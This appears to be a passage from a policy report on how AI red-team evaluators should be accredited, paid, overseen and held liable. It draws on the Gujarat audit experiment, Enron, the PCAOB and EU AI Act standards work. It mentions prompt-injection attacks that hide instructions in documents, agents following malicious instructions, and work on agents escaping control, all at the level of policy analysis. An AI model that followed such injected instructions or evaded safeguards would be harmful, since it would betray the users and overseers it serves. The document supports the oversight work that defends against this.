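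Evaluators may need security clearances as well as skill to test models on dangerous topics. US law treats much information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret, whoever produces it, so an evaluator without a clearance can't check whether a model's answer is correct. US clearances generally require citizenship and can take many months to get. Anthropic has had the US nuclear security agency test its models for knowledge of nuclear weapons design.

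Secrecy also interferes with accreditation. Assessors are supposed to watch the laboratory at work, and foreign peers are supposed to check the assessors. If the laboratory tests whether a model can help design a warhead, both may be kept out of the room. A proficiency test could use a harmless substitute, such as invented secrets, to check whether a team can get past a model's safeguards. That wouldn't show whether the team could recognise a dangerous answer, so governments would probably have to vouch for that ability themselves.

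**Credentials go out of date faster in AI than in most fields.** The IAPP requires holders of its main privacy credential to recertify every two years. OSCP certificates had no expiry date until 2024, when the company behind them added a version that lasts three years. A red-teamer who qualified two years ago may have learned attacks that no longer work on current models, and may never have tested an agent that can make payments.

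Accreditation bodies can grant a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory update its methods without a new application. For red teams, they could combine this with a proficiency test every six months that includes recently published kinds of attack. They should also watch for staff changes, because a laboratory's good score may depend on one person, much as a few skilled participants shaped the results of Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Accredited laboratories already have to report significant changes in key personnel, and a red team that loses its best attacker should retake the test.

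## How would evaluators be held accountable?

The company whose AI system is being tested usually chooses and pays the evaluator, and decides how much the evaluator may see. An evaluator who reports too many problems may not get another contract. Accreditation doesn't remove that pressure, because a skilled tester can still write a lenient report. The best evidence on how to counter it comes from a field experiment in India, where pollution auditors reported much more honestly once factories could no longer choose or pay them and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Nobody has set up a similar system for AI evaluators.

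### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly pollution audit. Many hire their own auditor, a private firm. The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification.

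*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

The economists ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half the plants under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

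1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. These "back-checks" measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
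4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To test the old system's honesty, the colleges also made back-checks at plants that still chose their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The auditors reported 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke as above the legal limit, but in the back-checks, 59% were above it. Auditors placed 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of back-checks fell in that range. The auditors apparently preferred figures that passed without looking too good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

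The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Better auditors can't explain the whole improvement, because audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported higher pollution at the plants that couldn't dismiss them. Some misreporting continued. Auditors in the new system still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

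Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. They had good reason to, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water at about 10% of the plants in the sample.

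### What carries over to red teams

The experiment shows that private auditors can become more honest when their income stops depending on the client's approval. It can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. A regulator that adopted only the cheapest change might improve audits very little.

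The economists also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. In Gujarat, auditors knew how to measure smoke, but many chose not to. A red team that misses a leak may be dishonest, lazy, unskilled or unlucky, and better incentives help mainly with the first two. Back-checks are also less conclusive for red-teaming. A college that measures the same chimney ten days later should get a similar reading, but a second red team will try different attacks, so it may find a leak that the first team missed even if the first team did nothing wrong.

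Random assignment also needs a reasonably large market. Gujarat's experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year. If only three organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone build a biological weapon, and two of them already work with its developer, choosing among them at random offers little protection. The method looks much more practical for banks' AI customer-service agents, since thousands of companies could need a test that many security firms could learn to do.

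### Making a lenient report costly

Independence rules list the relationships that disqualify an evaluator, such as owning shares in the developer or having designed the safeguards under test. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that developers can't shop around for a friendly evaluator. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. For example, a tester who passed the bank's agent might have to wait a year before taking a job at the bank, so that the job couldn't be a reward for the report.

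Cooling-off periods make hiring harder in a field where developers and evaluators recruit from the same small group. A two-year ban on everyone would exclude some of the best attackers. A one-year ban on those who led the test or signed the report would exclude fewer people and still cover those with the most influence over the result.

A regulator could collect a fee from each bank, assign the tester and pay a fixed rate. The bank would still bear the cost but couldn't bargain over the findings. The rate has to be realistic, though. If two testers at €1,500 a day each need ten days, the work costs €30,000, and a regulator that pays €10,000 will get a poor test no matter who chose the team. A flat fee also gives testers no reason to do more than the minimum, which is why Gujarat's accuracy bonus was useful. The disappointing results of ZEW's experiments with novelty bonuses suggest that such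 a bonus is harder to design for red teams.

**Repeat tests** could still catch a good deal of bad testing. The regulator would pick some of the agents that an evaluator had passed and send a second team to test each one again. That team would first replay the recorded attacks against the same version, which should expose invented logs, and then spend several days trying its own attacks. Suppose an evaluator tests 15 agents a year and the regulator rechecks three at random. If the evaluator faked five reports, the sample has a 74% chance of including at least one of them. If it faked only one, as a favour to its largest client, the chance is 20%. The regulator should therefore always recheck the most dangerous systems and choose at random only among the others.

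Publication lets other experts spot gaps in a report, and lets future clients compare an evaluator's past reports with later incidents. Criticizing a developer doesn't always end an evaluator's relationship with it. In a May review, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) concluded that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. Anthropic gave METR more access later that year. A bank's red-team report is harder to publish because it contains working attacks, but the bank could release a summary after fixing the agent.

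An evaluator can also lose its accreditation. This threat existed in Gujarat, yet almost three in ten readings there were falsely reassuring, so it deters evaluators only if someone checks their work and is willing to revoke accreditation. A regulator with only four qualified evaluators will hesitate to remove one. Fines, extra repeat tests, or a suspension limited to one kind of system would be easier to impose.

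### Enron and the overseer of auditors

Enron, an energy company, used partnerships to hide debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Early the next year, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to stay. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised on accounting standards, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

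At the time, large accounting firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a favourable review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save a firm that had employed about 28,000 people in the United States. Andersen's collapse left the world's largest companies with four big audit firms instead of five, so any regulator would worry about closing another.

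Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Auditors may no longer sell most consulting services to the companies they audit. A company still picks and pays its auditor, but its independent directors, rather than its managers, do the hiring and set the pay. The partner who leads an audit must hand over after five years. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm within the past year. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the US securities regulator, the SEC, testified in favour of doing so.

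The act also created an overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It is a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules, and its money comes mainly from a levy on listed companies. It works as follows:

1. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB.
2. Inspectors visit the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. They select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff.
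3. A public report describes the faults in those audits without naming the clients. Criticism of the firm's general quality controls stays confidential for a year, and the PCAOB publishes it only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem.
4. For serious misconduct, the PCAOB can fine a firm, bar individuals or cancel the registration.

It is hard to measure whether inspections improve audits, because so much else changed in 2002. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with auditors in countries that refused them, all of whom audited companies listed in the United States. Auditors who faced possible inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's random assignment,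 because countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but it points in the same direction. In 2020, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett reported that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected, up from 29% in 2020. The rate fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

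Firms can also prepare for an inspection if they learn what will be inspected. From 2015, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to review, which allowed it to revise those files beforehand. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An overseer that plants secret weaknesses to test AI evaluators would face the same risk of leaks, so its staff also need a cooling-off period before they can join an evaluator.

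Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar non-profit for AI auditing, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke accreditation. An overseer could learn a lot without finding new attacks itself, by selecting a past test at random and asking for the complete log, the hours each tester worked and every draft of the report. If a serious leak appeared in the second draft but not the fourth, the evaluator would have to explain why. The overseer could also ask which experts had left the work and why. An inspector who asked this about the Enron audit would have learned that Carl Bass was removed after he objected to the company's accounting.

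### Who can sue over a missed flaw

Suppose an evaluator tests a bank's AI agent and reports no leaks, and a month later the agent gives away 10,000 customers' account details. If the bank hired the evaluator, it can sue for breach of contract, though the contract probably caps the damages, perhaps at the evaluator's fee.

The bank has a weaker claim if the software company that built the agent hired the evaluator and the bank only read the report. In a 1931 New York case, a lender had relied on an audit of a rubber importer that proved insolvent. The court refused to hold the auditors liable to the lender for mere carelessness, fearing that one mistake could expose them to unlimited claims from strangers. Many American states now allow claims by a limited group that the auditor knew was relying on the audit. An evaluator would be more exposed if it wrote in its report that banks would use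 it to decide whether to buy the agent.

The bank's customers are even further removed from the evaluator, but they might have a stronger claim if it had issued a public seal. In 1969 a California appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. A badge in the agent's chat window also invites trust, unlike a confidential report. But courts are generally more willing to help people with physical injuries than people who have only lost money, and outcomes vary by country. Women with PIP breast implants won damages from the certifier in France but not in Germany.

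The claimant must also show that the evaluator was careless. A missed leak alone doesn't prove that, because a leaky agent can pass even a long test by luck. A court would have to ask what a reasonably careful evaluator would have done with the same time and access. Testing the wrong version or leaving out attacks that the contract required would be careless. An evaluator who wrote "the agent is secure" after finding nothing in ten days could be liable for the wording even if the testing was good.

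Judge Learned Hand, who decided the case of the tugs without radios, later proposed a formula for carelessness. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose half a day spent testing uploaded documents for hidden instructions costs €1,000 and has a 2% chance of preventing a €1 million leak. That half-day is worth €20,000 on average, so skipping it is careless. An extra day of open-ended attacks might cost €1,500 and have a 0.1% chance of preventing the same leak, which makes it worth only €1,000, so the evaluator could reasonably stop. Nobody knows these probabilities this precisely, and in practice each side would hire an expert to argue about them. A published standard for red-teaming would narrow the argument considerably.

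A claimant must also prove that the evaluator's carelessness caused the loss. If a careful test would have had a 40% chance of finding the leak, most courts would award nothing, because a careful evaluator would probably have missed it too. French courts can compensate a lost chance, in this case with 40% of the loss. Elsewhere, careless evaluators may escape liability when flaws are hard to find. An overseer avoids this problem because it can punish a badly run test even if no one has been harmed.

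Liability also means little if the evaluator can't pay. A five-person laboratory with €1 million of insurance can't compensate a bank for a €5 million leak. Insurers could require good methods as a condition of cover, as they might for the software company, but they have few past claims to base prices on. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. If insurers excluded evaluators' mistakes as well, small laboratories might have to leave the market.

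### Safe harbours for good-faith testers

A safe harbour protects people from legal consequences if they follow certain rules. For red-teamers, it could mean protection from legal action by the company whose system they attack or by the people they fail to warn.

There is a strong case for protecting testers from the companies whose systems they test. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing computers without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under it, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing them or closing their accounts. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise to do neither, as long as researchers follow rules on responsible disclosure. Developers can object that a criminal caught extracting dangerous information will claim to be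 a researcher. That excuse would be less convincing if testers had to register beforehand and privately report what they found.

Protecting evaluators from damages for flaws they miss is more contentious. A laboratory that earns €30,000 from a test can hardly accept the risk of a €5 million claim. Without some protection, careful evaluators may turn the work down while those with no assets to lose accept it. Others may hedge their reports until they are useless. But full immunity would leave injured customers with one less party to sue and weaken evaluators' incentive to look hard for flaws.

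Brundage and colleagues propose a conditional safe harbour that would protect auditors who follow established best practice without leaving a gap in liability. One version would cap the damages an evaluator owes at the amount of insurance it is required to carry, and lift the cap if the evaluator invented results, hid a finding or ignored an obvious danger. Customers could still sue the company that deployed the system, such as a bank. That seems a fair exchange, provided an overseer checks whether evaluators follow the practices the cap depends on.

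### The Accord's missing definitions

The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the major risks. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

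Avani Desai's article discloses that she runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells AI assurance. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm in this business, makes a related argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He says a credible audit market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both firms would probably benefit from rules that favour established auditors. But Gujarat's prices support Sullivan's point, because letting clients choose their auditor had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one.

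If audit firms write the rules, they could also undervalue skill at breaking into systems. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. She also warns that very expensive assessments would exclude smaller developers.

Even without a new law, each signatory could publish its auditor's name and fee, any other business it does with the auditor, the scope of the work, and who may edit the report before publication. Readers could then see which companies had hired their own consultants as auditors.

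### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Payment is a smaller problem at METR than at a commercial auditor. METR relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a significant amount of free model access from those companies and needs their permission to see anything confidential.

METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at roughly two and a half full-time employees and some fifteen interviews. The team wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research, because faster progress leaves less time to make each new model safe. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR relied on interviews and company records and did not ask to use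 the unreleased models itself, so this was not a red-team exercise. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see which important evidence is missing, but they can't check whether it supports METR's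 conclusions.

Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. Earlier in the year, METR studied the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That study dealt with a different subject, though, and methods for speeding up AI research may be more valuable to competitors.

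Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks before the assessment, argues that some safety information could help malicious actors and that other details, such as those on computing and training, are commercially sensitive. The company's general approach is therefore to give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

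There are serious reasons to allow redaction. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing ways to speed it up would add to the danger. Developers might also refuse to give deep access if everything an evaluator saw could be published. But a developer can use the same right to redact to hide embarrassing facts, and under this agreement Anthropic decided what to remove.

The deep access did reveal a figure that public documents had blurred. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had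 already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

SE Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties don't determine its findings. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could decline individual requests or end the arrangement.

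Financial auditing keeps a company's records confidential but still allows checks on the auditor, because PCAOB inspectors can read the auditor's working papers. No outside inspector had a similar right to see the evidence behind METR's assessment. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report, and the company declined. On 4 December 2026, he asked again, this time for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

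Anthropic could reasonably worry that politicians leak and that few of them can interpret training data. A permanent overseer with technical staff and a legal duty of secrecy would be a more suitable reader. The developer could redact the public version, but the overseer would receive everything and could restore redacted passages that were merely embarrassing. In the bank's case, the overseer would read the exact message that extracted the account number. Customers would learn which version the team tested, how many days the team spent and whether the bank had fixed the leak.

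## Should standards bodies or public authorities write the tests?

Standards bodies and public authorities should probably divide the work. A standards body can write the procedure, the scoring rules and the report format, which change slowly and which companies in many countries need to share. A public authority is better placed to keep the set of test attacks, because it can replace them quickly and draw on secret intelligence. Standards committees can be slow. The first standard written for Europe's AI Act arrived in October 2026, about a year and a half late, and it covers quality management rather than testing.

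### What a committee does well

In 2019 Peter Cihon, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI governance should use bodies such as ISO and IEC. These bodies already had a way of reaching agreement between countries, and he expected market pressure and trade rules to get their standards adopted more widely than any national law.

A common test also saves money. Suppose the software company that supplies the bank's customer-service agent sells it in all 27 EU countries, and a proper red-team test costs €30,000. If each national regulator wrote its own test, the company would pay €810,000 for every major version. With a shared standard, it could pay €30,000 per version, provided the regulators all accepted the report.

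Public authorities may not accept a standard, even if it is international. The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that many AI companies already advertise, could satisfy the AI Act's rule on quality management. It told the EU's Ombudsman that it decided against this because the standard and the Act define "risk" in fundamentally different ways. ISO's management standards deal largely with risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act is about harm to people. A company certified against ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has to do more to comply with the Act.

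Standards bodies can also call on engineers who build the products. The Commission defends a central role for industry by saying that the work is highly technical and that companies are the main users of the standards. That is a good argument for letting developers help write rules on logs, version numbers and test environments. It is a weaker argument for letting them help write the attacks, because committee members may know a lot about AI but have never broken into an agent.

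### Europe's late standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021. Its work for the AI Act has gone like this:

- **May 2023:** The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. GPT-4 was two months old, and the Act itself was still under negotiation.
- **April 2025:** The deadline passed without them. CEN-CENELEC now expected to finish in 2026, Euronews reported.
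- **June 2025:** The Commission updated its request. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline from its research service, gives the new deadline as August 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from CEN-CENELEC, gives it as August 2026. Most of the standards missed both dates.
- **October 2025:** CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.
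- **October 2026:** The Commission cited the first one, EN 18286, in the Official Journal. It announced this on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

The rest were still in development that month. According to a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, these included the standards on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The list also shows that the committee published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists before finishing the one on cybersecurity.

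Nobody has started work on a harmonised standard for the AI Act's adversarial-testing duty. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

Slow consensus explains only part of the delay. CEN-CENELEC also notes in its slides that the standards are the first of their kind and that many of the experts were new to drafting. The Commission added to the delay by asking for standards before the law was final and then changing the request. When a dozen of its officials and researchers reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. Critics usually want standards bodies to be both faster and more open to outsiders, but including outsiders can slow the work because they need time to learn how to draft standards.

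The emergency measures traded some openness for speed. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would still comment on each draft, and the public enquiry would go ahead. But if the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote that normally follows and leave any comments for the next edition.

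Suppose a security researcher points out during the enquiry that a draft standard omits attacks that hide instructions in documents. Under the fast track, CEN-CENELEC could publish the standard with that gap and fix it later, but companies might by then have relied on it for a year or more. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the fast track could undermine consensus. CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. The fast track seems acceptable for a standard on record-keeping, where a gap is mostly a nuisance, but riskier for a list of attacks.

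Committees don't always take this long. ETSI turned its AI security specification into a full standard in eight months. Even that would be too slow for a list of attacks, though it would be fine for rules on how to report them.

### Who sits on the committee

More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended JTC 21's plenary meeting in Norway in May 2025, and over 1,000 more worked in national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*.

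Two counts conflict on whom the committee's experts represent. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. In a questionnaire launched that March by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

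The counts may differ because the campaigners looked at members of the main committee, while the questionnaire went to the working groups and depended on who replied. Some "independents" may also be consultants with industry clients. The Commission can't resolve the difference because it holds no official statistics. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

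Headcount is a poor measure of influence, because a large developer can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, while a charity may have one person covering several committees. The EU tries to narrow this gap by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standards work. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year on average, but that has to cover every subject, including toys and lifts as well as AI. The environmental organisation mostly only monitors the AI work.

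Some evidence suggests that big companies don't control all standards work. A convenor from Small Business Standards, one of the four funded organisations, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, the one AI standard cited so far. A trade union representative leads the inclusiveness task group. But chairing a group doesn't guarantee winning its technical arguments, and outsiders can't read the minutes to find out who won.

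### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that the public should know who writes harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, as the EU's top court has held. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

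The European Commission replied in February 2026 that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It argued that the court's rulings on access therefore don't cover drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission also rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, saying they would exclude AI providers and the committee would lose their knowledge.

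The second argument has merit, but publishing affiliations wouldn't exclude anyone. If an expert proposes that partial account numbers shouldn't count as leaks, people reading the draft have good reason to ask whether he works for a company that sells banking agents. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct currently bars other participants from disclosing his affiliation without consent.

The first argument may be right in law, but it means that full access begins only after the important choices have been made. Anyone can comment earlier, during the public enquiry, though not always easily. DIN (2026) listed the draft on AI cybersecurity at €149.80 and upwards during its two-month enquiry, although registered users can normally read and comment on drafts for free through DIN's portal. The committee publishes a newsletter to widen participation, which had about 500 subscribers. ETUC's *AI standardisation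 Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers subscribers to their national standards body for details.

In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked by letter for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency (Anjinho, 2026). She closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the bodies to open up their procedures, and made several suggestions.

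On 27 November, the European Ombudsman announced the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman can't order the Commission to do anything, and the Commission maintains that the standards bodies' internal rules are for those bodies to decide. The easiest improvement would be to list each expert's employer and main clients in future drafts.

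### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, two legal scholars, argued in 2021 that much of the real rule-making under the AI Act would happen in standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights. Their objection would apply even if every meeting were public and every industry expert were honest.

A rule that allows the bank's agent one leak in 1,000 attempts sets how much risk customers must bear so that the bank can offer a cheaper service. A stricter rule might make the agent refuse to discuss accounts with people who have lost their phone or struggle with passwords. Engineers can estimate both effects, but they have no special authority to choose between them.

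Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards, a standard should avoid interpreting the law, and its wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A test of whether a log records the date can follow both rules. But if the law requires an "appropriate" level of security, setting any pass mark means interpreting the law. The standards committee could instead define how to measure leaks and let a legislature or regulator that voters can hold responsible set the pass mark.

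The same checklist creates a second problem for red-teaming. Its criteria include that tests should be reproducible and that requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of its maker. A clause that requires three experienced teams to attack the system for ten days each is hard to reconcile with either criterion. The Commission has some flexibility, since EN 18286 is about how a company organises its work. But a committee that wants its standard cited may well prefer a fixed set of prompts to a serious attempt to break the system.

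### Four alternatives to a committee

State institutes can write and run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They could adapt their attacks to each model without waiting for a standards committee to vote. The institute also works with Britain's intelligence and defence specialists, who know about threats that an open committee could not discuss.

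However, the British institute started without legal power to demand access to models, and its American counterpart, CAISI, also relies on agreements with developers. An institute that criticises a developer too harshly could lose its access. It also answers to a government with its own interests. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The US Commerce Secretary used the evaluation to warn against relying on foreign AI. Even if the measurements are accurate, the Chinese government is unlikely to accept them as the basis for a certificate.

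The Commission could write common specifications itself. A company that departed from them would have to justify its own method as at least equivalent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

The Commission may not yet be able to adopt common specifications for general-purpose models. Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows them only after the Commission has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. The Commission has made no such request for these models. A separate provision would let it set common rules if it judged the Code of Practice inadequate, but it has endorsed the Code. Common specifications would also be public, so they wouldn't keep attacks secret any better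 than a standard does.

**Industry bodies** know the most about recent attacks because their members see attacks on their own products before anyone else. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats. A forum of six companies can agree on a method in weeks, but its members would be writing the tests for their own products. A regulator should ask the Forum for attacks, and perhaps oblige its members to supply them, but shouldn't let it choose which ones the tests include.

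**Licensed private verifiers** would compete to write better tests. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed such a market in 2023. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to hire one. California's new verification organisations are a voluntary and milder version. Competition could produce new methods quickly, but AI companies may also look for the most lenient verifier, as Gujarat's factories did with their pollution auditors. The government would have to compare the verifiers' results, which is difficult without some tests of its own.

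| Who writes the test | Speed | Secret threat information | Independence from developers | Acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Usually years | Almost none, since hundreds of people see the drafts | Mixed; developers help to write it | Best, if foreign regulators recognise the standard |
| State institute | Days or weeks for a new attack | Best | Good on money, weaker where access is voluntary | Reasonable among allies, poor among rivals |
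| Commission | Probably a year or so | Some, but the text is public | Fairly good, despite lobbying | Legal effect only in the EU |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weeks | Members' own incidents | Poor | Wide among members, uncertain among regulators |
| Licensed verifiers | Weeks | Only with security clearance | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Little without mutual recognition |

### Public tests and secret tests

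Keeping a test secret makes it harder for developers to train their models on it. But a company that fails can't easily tell whether it was treated fairly, and the public can't tell whether a company that passed faced a serious attack.

NIST has handled a similar problem in face recognition for years. Developers from many countries send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against photographs that the developers never see. NIST publishes the method and the results. In a 2019 report on 189 algorithms from 99 developers, NIST found that false matches were often at least ten times as common in some demographic groups as in others. A separate ISO/IEC standard sets out how to test biometric systems and report the results. Foreign companies take part even though a US agency holds the photographs, partly because a good score helps them sell their software.

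AI models are harder to test this way because developers rarely hand them over. If NIST attacks a model over the internet, every prompt passes through the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to read the prompts, as signatories of the EU's Code of Practice do, but the tester can't easily check. The authority should therefore treat an attack as secret only until its first use, unless it can run the model on its own machines.

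Suppose an authority holds 2,000 attacks and draws 200 at random for each test. A bank tested once sees 10% of them. But if one software company supplies ten banks and can read all their logs, it will have seen about 65% once each bank has been tested. The authority would therefore have to keep track of suppliers as well as banks, and keep adding attacks.

A company that fails also needs a way to object. The procedure could be as follows:

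1. The authority gives the bank a transcript of every leak. The bank checks that the account number was real and that the authority tested the right version.
2. If the bank still objects, a reviewer from outside the authority examines the whole set of attacks in confidence. The reviewer checks that they belong to the published categories and that other banks faced a comparable set.
3. If the test was unfair, the reviewer orders a new one with fresh attacks.
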